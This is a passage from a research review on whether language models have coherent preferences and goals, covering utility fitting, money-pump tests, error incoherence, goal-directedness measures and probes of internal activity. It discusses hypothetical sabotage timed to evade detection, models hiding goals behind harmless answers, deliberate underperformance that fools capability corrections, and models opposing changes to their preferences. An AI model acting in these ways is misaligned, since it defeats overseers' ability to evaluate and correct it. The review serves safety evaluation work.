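The study also included lotteries. If a model's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility fitted to a lottery should equal the lottery's expected utility. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the possible winners of an election. This is better evidence that the models' preferences fit expected utility theory than a ranking without cycles would be, though the gap did not disappear.

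Forcing a model to choose doesn't show that its preferences are complete. The researchers used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models answered more consistently across repetitions and orderings. But the completeness axiom allows indifference, so a model can satisfy it without being decisive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" differently, to mean the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered.

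In one example from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and their predictions were more accurate when they treated such answers as an even split. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. Thornley's test of adding a little money would be a better test, because it would help to tell the two apart. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, a gap would be the better explanation.

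### How the format of the question changes the answer

In the study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came partly from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

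Five models also gave unstable answers to 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to explain themselves before rating a cover letter significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

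*Utility Engineering* answers some of this criticism with robustness checks. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities they recovered from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated. But these checks all kept the forced choice, so they don't address the objection about the neutral answer.

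The researchers also point out that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. The neutral answer could be a trained response that conceals a ranking, or the ranking could be a product of the forced choice. Varying the number of people in each option would help distinguish these explanations. If the choice is between saving nine people in one country and one person in another, a model that values all lives equally should save the nine, whether or not it can give a neutral answer.

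### One ranking or several

Researchers who fit a single utility function usually treat the remaining inconsistency as noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit.

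If noise affects every item equally, choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, and B over C 70 per cent of the time, should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The models remained significantly inconsistent when the researchers fixed the wording and order of the options.

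This doesn't quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model allows some outcomes' utilities to be noisier than others. Suppose A's utility averages 2 with a standard deviation of 5, while B's is always 1 and C's is always 0. B always beats C, but A beats C only about 66 per cent of the time, which breaks the rule even though the averages form a single ranking.

One of the two standards in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) is weaker and requires only that a single ranking agree with the model's more frequent choice in every pair. Some of the choices that Chawla and colleagues observed fail even this standard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce that pattern, however unevenly the noise is spread.

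Chawla and colleagues often got better predictions by assuming that a model picks one of several rankings at random and then follows it, with some noise. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, the human data needed the equivalent of about 2.6, and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. But some of these rankings may just be different ways of guessing rather than values. OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five for the populations of cities, which have only one correct ranking.

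An average across conversations is hard for a safety reviewer to interpret because a model may have several preference rankings. A model that followed a harmless ranking in most conversations and a dangerous one in a few might look only slightly inconsistent overall while behaving quite consistently within each conversation.

### Choices that models have to carry out

In these surveys, a model's answer has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. These ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and included Claude Opus 4.6, whose goals Anthropic assessed in its February report. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a job, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work.

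The models had clear preferences. They were more likely to choose the short version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, but they couldn't test this directly because they had no access to versions of the models from before later training.

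More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Part of this correlation came from a bias towards options in a particular position. Without the six most biased models, it was −0.60. For professional work, excluding the most biased models in the same way left a correlation of −0.25 across 13 models, which is not distinguishable from zero.

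Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. They are right if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. But a reviewer who wants to know about a model's goals should separate cycles caused by a habit of picking the first option from other cycles, since that habit is very weak evidence of what the model is trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate coherence.

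Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts. They told the models that if the result won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

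| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is consistent with chance. The other two show that the models could produce better or worse work, and that what the sponsor would fund could affect the quality. If an agent cared about the funded outcomes and believed the offer, it would have tried harder for the ones it preferred.

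But the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and the experiment measured only the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman cite experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused, with mixed results for task performance. So how a model ranks outcomes may influence what it recommends without making it work harder for the outcomes it prefers. That is much less than most people mean by having a goal, although biased recommendations could still do harm.

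### The economists' test and the money-pump index

Economists can measure the monetary cost of inconsistency, which a count of cycles doesn't show. They use purchases instead of answers to questions. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), roughly, these comparisons must not form a cycle in which some purchase cost more than the next bundle would have cost. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

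Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example in which a shopper fails the test. Call the goods tea and bread:

| | Price of tea | Price of bread | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 2 bread | $5 | $4 |
| February | $2 | $1 | 2 tea, 1 bread | $5 | $4 |

Each month the shopper chooses between two bundles, A and B, and buys the one that costs $1 more. In January, a trader who knows this can sell her A for $5 and buy B for $4. In February, the trader can sell her B for $5 and buy back A for $4. The trader ends up with the same goods as before and a $2 profit.

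*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) defines the money-pump index as this profit divided by what the shopper spent in the cycle, which gives 2/10, or 20 per cent. Afriat's efficiency index instead measures how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradiction disappeared. Here it is 0.8, because at budgets below $4 neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle.

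Lanier and colleagues proved that the most profit a trader could make from all the shopper's purchases together equals the smallest amount of money she could have wasted under any well-behaved utility function. The result connects being exploitable with failing to maximize utility, but it relies on a stricter standard than GARP. For instance, suppose she buys one apple at $1 and, after a pay rise, two apples at $2 each. She spends $5, but could have bought the same three apples for $4 by buying two at the lower price. Her purchases satisfy GARP, yet they count as a money pump because the measure doesn't account for her higher income.

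According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-3.5 in 2023, giving it budgets to allocate in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects achieved in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and a later study by Wen found that giving a model a role, such as biotechnology expert, made it considerably less consistent. These results are now mainly of historical interest, though they show that a fairly weak model can score almost perfectly on a narrow test.

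The method is harder to apply to the choices that matter for safety, because monitoring and sabotage don't have prices. Purchases by agents that buy computing time or data at changing prices would be more natural evidence. Even so, an agent could spend its budget with perfect efficiency on a harmful project.

### Whether a model's errors are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

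error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a score near 1 means nearly all its error is random.

For coding, they used the results of unit tests, which check whether a program works. Suppose a model passes one such test with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Its average result is p, so

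- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that passes once in ten scores 0.1. Over many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates, weighted toward the tests the model fails most often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now well behind the frontier. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real software repairs, and questions about advanced AI risks such as self-preservation. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question, and split the error for multiple-choice answers in a similar way.

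The study's clearest finding is that error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, which might have explained this, so the study also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar. By contrast, asking a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error incoherence in most models.

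The findings on scale were mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to the minimum, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

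Averaging several attempts also lowers error incoherence. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, so its error incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error incoherence to about 0.23. Error incoherence therefore depends on both the model and how people use it. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

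### Objections to the conclusions about misalignment

Critics have objected that the length of the reasoning may reflect the question more than the model. Perhaps a short argument about a given science question can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can be found for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was used. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

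Another complaint, that the finding is trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on harder tasks, is less convincing for the coding results. On a single test, the formula above implies that error incoherence falls as the model becomes less likely to pass. Over many tests, it can rise or fall, depending on which tests the model fails more often.

A more serious objection is that error incoherence measures the make-up of a model's errors, not how many there are or why they occur. Suppose a model sabotages one run in 20, chosen at random to avoid suspicion, and does the rest perfectly. It passes the test 95 per cent of the time, so its error incoherence is 0.95. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer every time scores 0. If we read the scores as Hägele and colleagues suggest, we would take the sabotage for accidents and the broken program's errors for misalignment.

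A saboteur that always attacked the same tasks would show up as biased, as their account predicts, but only if the evaluation included those tasks. Bias can also come from lack of ability. The small networks in the optimization experiment stopped making progress because they could no longer follow the correct path, so their bias need not mean that they were pursuing a different goal. The lower bias of the larger networks is therefore weak evidence that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue goals reliably.

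Critics also thought the paper overstated the link between scale and incoherence. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and present their results as one piece of evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. They acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. They also warn that a model could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

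### Why error incoherence is not a violation of the axioms

The preference axioms compare an agent's choices with one another. Error incoherence compares repeated attempts at one task with a target that somebody else has set. An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other:

| Agent | Do its preferences satisfy the axioms? | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| An archer who wants only to hit the bullseye but has unsteady hands, so that the misses average out | Yes | 1 |
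| An archer who deliberately hits the same tree instead of the target | Yes | 0 |
| A trader who always accepts the circular swaps of fruit, when the owner wants every swap refused | No | 0 |

High error incoherence is therefore no evidence that a model's preferences are circular or incomplete, and it doesn't make the theorems inapplicable. Low error incoherence doesn't show that the axioms hold.

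Anthropic's use of "coherent" also differs from both standards. A model that always planted a flaw in one bank's software would have an error incoherence of 0 on that task, even if its misalignment was context-dependent as Anthropic used the term in February.

### What a consistency score tells a reviewer

A high score on a forced-choice test means that one ranking predicts most of the model's answers to such questions. The reviewer can then examine the ranking for worrying preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, for example, more capable models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, but were also more opposed to having their preferences changed. These are stated preferences, however, and a model hiding a goal would have a reason to give harmless answers consistently.

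The score itself does little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones if capable models of both kinds usually score high. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and expects a high score from 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones. After a high score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2 per cent.

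On the same invented figures, a low score would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to about 1 per cent. Any reassurance this gives a developer depends entirely on the assumption that only 1 per cent of dangerous models score low. A dangerous model could score low because it favours the first option, switches between several rankings, or deliberately answers at random. If dangerous models scored low as often as harmless ones, a low score would leave the chance at 5 per cent.

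Researchers could replace the invented figures with measurements by giving the same forced-choice tests to ordinary models and to models that Anthropic has trained to have misaligned objectives and conceal them. This would show whether the two groups' scores differ.

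## Measures of goal-directedness for a specific model

A consistency score describes how well a model's choices fit together, but gives little indication of whether the model is trying to bring anything about. Other researchers have tried to measure directly how goal-directed a particular system is. Most of them use "goal-directed" in its predictive sense.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. We can work from its mechanics, as we do with a falling stone, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as we do with people. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between them into a calculation. In their terms, a device follows a rule that maps inputs straight to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with some rate of error. Starting from even odds, they apply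 Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

Each probability on the right is an average over many candidate agents or devices. One device that fits perfectly therefore adds little to the average for its class if the class also contains trillions that don't.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to what was directly in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. The agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the triangle's moves, so lower is better:

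| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The gap of 6.85 in the first row means that the moves are about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description scored 64.5 and agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals along the way, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent instead. They call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge.

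The choice of devices matters just as much. If the list includes every possible program, one of them takes a goal and plans how to achieve it, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding the fixed length of that planner to the description. The evidence for "agent" then has an upper limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which reduces the problem.

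### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random.

A goal doesn't predict behaviour by itself, because it leaves open how competent the agent is. For every level of success the agent could have, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and its success. The score uses whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the system's actual policy π:

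MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. For a single choice like this, the most random policies all have the form

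P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it goes the right way more and more reliably. The policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which requires e^(2β) = 4, or β ≈ 0.69. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so

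MEG ≈ −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that goes the right way 95 per cent of the time scores 0.49, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum for ten such choices is 6.9, so scores from long and short tasks aren't directly comparable.

Multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the MEG score unchanged, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but this would not remove every ambiguity. Suppose the coding model from the earlier example chooses between a secure and an insecure version of each function, and picks the insecure one 2 per cent of the time. It scores about 0.60 for the goal of writing secure code and exactly the same for the goal of writing insecure code. A reviewer can see which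 version the model usually writes, but MEG treats the other 2 per cent as random error, so the score doesn't show whether those choices were deliberate.

Because this measure compares a goal only with chance as an explanation of behaviour, a system with fixed responses can also get the maximum score. If the cheese is always on the right, a clockwork toy that only turns right scores as high for goal-directedness towards cheese as a mouse can. Orseau and colleagues' method would at least include a device that always turns right among the possible explanations.

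### Searching for an unknown goal

A safety reviewer often has no particular goal to test. For that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and report the highest score in the class.

Measures of goal-directedness have to restrict the class of utility functions they consider. If the utility functions can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. The functions should therefore depend only on other variables, such as a mouse's final position rather than its moves. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

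The search represents the utility function as a small neural network and adjusts it step by step to improve the predictions. The search can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

They tested the method on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards zero whether or not they gave the method the goal. They then widened the goal from one square to as many as four, using an optimal policy each time. The score for the true goal fell, because a wider goal is easier to reach by accident. The score from searching for a utility function stayed high, because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the true one.

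The search correctly detected that the agent had a goal but favoured one that was too narrow. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a real model, concluding that its goal is to obtain one company's credentials when its actual goal is to obtain any credentials.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through certain variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore show it in how it affects the state of the world tomorrow. This lets a reviewer look for signs of the goal without waiting a week, but it also means that a high score doesn't distinguish the agent's ultimate goal from a step towards it.

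The score also covers only the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. A low score is weak evidence that the system is not goal-directed, because the system may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

### Separating unwillingness from inability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese badly and still go the wrong way one time in five. Unless the observer's model includes its poor sense of smell, this mouse would score 0.19, the same as a mouse that knows where the cheese is but only sometimes tries to get it.

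Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that corrects for this. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor. To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the system on each one separately.

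In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and an average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. In the matching subtask, the model only has to report the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors in this subtask, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured every block as accurately as it did there.

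With four blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one 17 cm. Here are two invented models whose real towers are equally tall:

| | Expected from subtask | Actual average | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but careless | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67 |
| Inaccurate but diligent | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 |

In the first of the three other tasks, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

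Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

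The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the tasks measure a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities implied. Long conversations can also degrade a model's performance, so the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so conversation length was not the main reason they fell short on it.

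The correction relies on models performing the subtasks as well as they can. A model that underperforms on them appears less capable and therefore more goal-directed on the main task, so a model that deliberately hid its abilities could get a perfect score.

More importantly for a safety case, the study measures only how fully a model pursues a goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model may have goals from training, such as keeping its answers short, that compete with measuring the blocks carefully. A low score might therefore reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals. A model could also score high while having a hidden goal that never interferes with stacking blocks.

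The score also doesn't measure over-eagerness. The blocks environment offers no forbidden shortcuts, so even a score of 1 doesn't show whether a model would take such a shortcut if one were available.

### Looking at internal activity

Behaviour alone can't determine a goal, so some researchers also examine the inside of the network. Xu and Rivera do this without specifying a goal. They take the likelihood of obtaining a given policy by optimizing for a randomly chosen sparse reward, and divide it by the likelihood of obtaining that policy by a less demanding procedure, such as picking one at random. They estimate this ratio with a classifier that predicts which procedure produced the policy. If the classifier assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the first procedure, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

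They tried something similar on a language model by training versions of Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems, with the training signal coming from one token of each answer, ten tokens or all of them. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their activations, even when the versions had trained on a different dataset. But it is far from clear that learning from one token per answer makes a model more goal-directed than learning from every token, so the classifier may have detected some other effect of the training.

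In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the goal was known. The model, OpenAI's small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, but reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. So its success didn't depend on a habit such as preferring to move right.

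Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, for example from games. Their instructions also explained how keys and doors work, which may have encouraged the model to pick up the key.

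They then trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason about a move and from just after it finished.

| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move (25% by chance) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps |

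Reasoning seems to replace some of the information about the grid with information about what to do next. Plans of five or more moves were also slightly easier to decode from the activations before reasoning than after it, though the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time.

Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded map to distinguish inability from a lack of goal-directedness. They checked whether the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the map had been accurate, and on average 58 per cent would have been. This fits a model that aims for the goal but misperceives the grid. However, two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some matches would arise by chance. Most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one, which suggests that the decoded map was often less accurate than whatever the model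 was using.

Most of this evidence is correlational, but Arghal and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They took activations from a run with a different goal location or starting position and inserted them into the original run. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers always did, but this is close to giving the model a different grid or a finished decision. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the decoded information drives the model's actions.

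Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found a representation of the next step in the outputs of 122 attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. A few tokens before the model began writing code for a step, they could decode a correct description of that step from these outputs more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the outputs while the model was processing a program in another language, it usually wrote different code that carried out the same step.

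This is good evidence of an internal state that precedes an action and causes it without specifying how to carry it out. But the model has other routes to the instructions, since cutting off these heads' access to them hardly affected its performance until the researchers extended the cut to 250 heads. The steps also came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has done so far, rather than carrying a goal forward as it writes. A goal of the model's own would have to come from somewhere other than the instructions, such as the weights. The researchers do report informative readouts from a model with misaligned intentions, which is closer to what a safety reviewer needs.

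### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize both behavioural and internal measures of goal-directedness. The problems they raise are not limited to the maze without cheese and the mouse whose exact goal is unclear.

One limitation is that MEG treats the rest of the world as an environment that doesn't reason about the system being measured. This is a poor description of a model that works with people and other AI agents. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it. It may have a bad nose, or it may be bluffing. Telling which requires modeling what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

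Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals inside a network. Different networks, or even different parts of the same one, could implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that their classifiers could not identify a network's task from its weights better than chance. A second problem is that a mouse that searches only for yellow things may reliably find cheese without representing cheese.

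That experiment is weak evidence about language models. The small networks only sorted data points into classes, and raw weights are much harder to interpret than activations. The representation that Sen Sharma and colleagues transferred between programs shows that at least some goals have a recognizable form inside a single model.

Two other papers support the deeper objection that the observer's choices determine the answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can in principle be told apart from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues assume.

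The best reply is to accept that a goal-directedness score depends on the choice of objective, variables and environment, and to state those choices. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a formal measure states which candidate objective it is relative to. Once two reviewers agree on all three choices, they will get the same score. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed cameras still work. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical heuristics, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings. Some of their examples are also less convincing when the score is read as relative to an objective. The mouse in an empty maze scores zero, but this means only that its wandering is no evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese.

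This reply works well for testing a specific suspicion, such as that a model is trying to disable its monitoring. It works less well for a claim that a model has no dangerous goals, because the list of candidate goals must then include any dangerous goal the model has, and no score can show that the list does.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that the results would depend on how closely the simulation matches later use. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also avoid the question of what goals a system really has. They propose using five observable dimensions to score how far a system functions like an intentional actor, so that oversight can be proportionate. A regulator might use these scores to decide which systems to supervise closely, but they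 would not show which goals to look for.

### How the measures compare

| | Must the goal be known? | Does capability confound the score? | Does it use internals? | Has anyone run it on frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | No, but it must be among the candidates | Partly, though a clumsy agent can still be recognized | No | No, only on a toy maze |
| MacDermott and colleagues | No, but a search gives only a lower bound | Yes | No | No, only on a small grid |
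| Xu and Rivera | No | Probably | Yes, in the language model test | No, only on Llama 2 7B |
| Everitt and colleagues | Yes | Much less, if models try on the subtasks | No | Yes, on those of spring 2025 |
| Arghal and colleagues | Yes | Partly corrected with the decoded map | Yes | No, apart from an informal trial of behaviour |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Yes, the steps are in the prompt | Not a score of this kind | Yes, with causal tests | No, only on open-weight Qwen |

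The informal trial used GPT-5.1 on partly hidden grids. The model kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends, and Arghal and colleagues dropped that version because they couldn't tell whether the model lacked ability or goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also found newer models difficult to test systematically, because the reasoning models they tried often invented the environment's replies.

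A reviewer of a new frontier model would want a method that finds unknown goals, corrects for the model's ability and uses the network's internal states. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine two of these by searching for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. This would cover goals that no variable outside the network captures, but it would also enlarge the class of functions to search, making it easier for some function to fit whatever the model does.

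## The steps from a theorem to a safety claim

No existing measure can establish what a frontier model is trying to achieve, so anyone who argues from a theorem to a model's goals has to rely partly on assumptions. To use a coherence theorem against Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, a critic has to establish six things, and mathematicians have proved only the first.

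| Step | Status for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximizes the expected value of some utility function | Proved |
| 2. The model's preferences satisfy the axioms | Partly measured: capable models have few cycles, but forced choices can't show completeness |
| 3. They satisfy the axioms in deployment as well as in tests | Assumed |
| 4. The utility function ranks outcomes in the world, not the model's own actions | Assumed |
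| 5. The same function applies in very different contexts | Partly measured: "completing assigned tasks" fits most of the misbehaviour that Anthropic saw |
| 6. Maximizing it would lead the model to catastrophic sabotage | Assumed by the critic; Anthropic looked for signs of it and found none |

Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. If the critic is 80 per cent sure of each of steps 2 to 5, given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is

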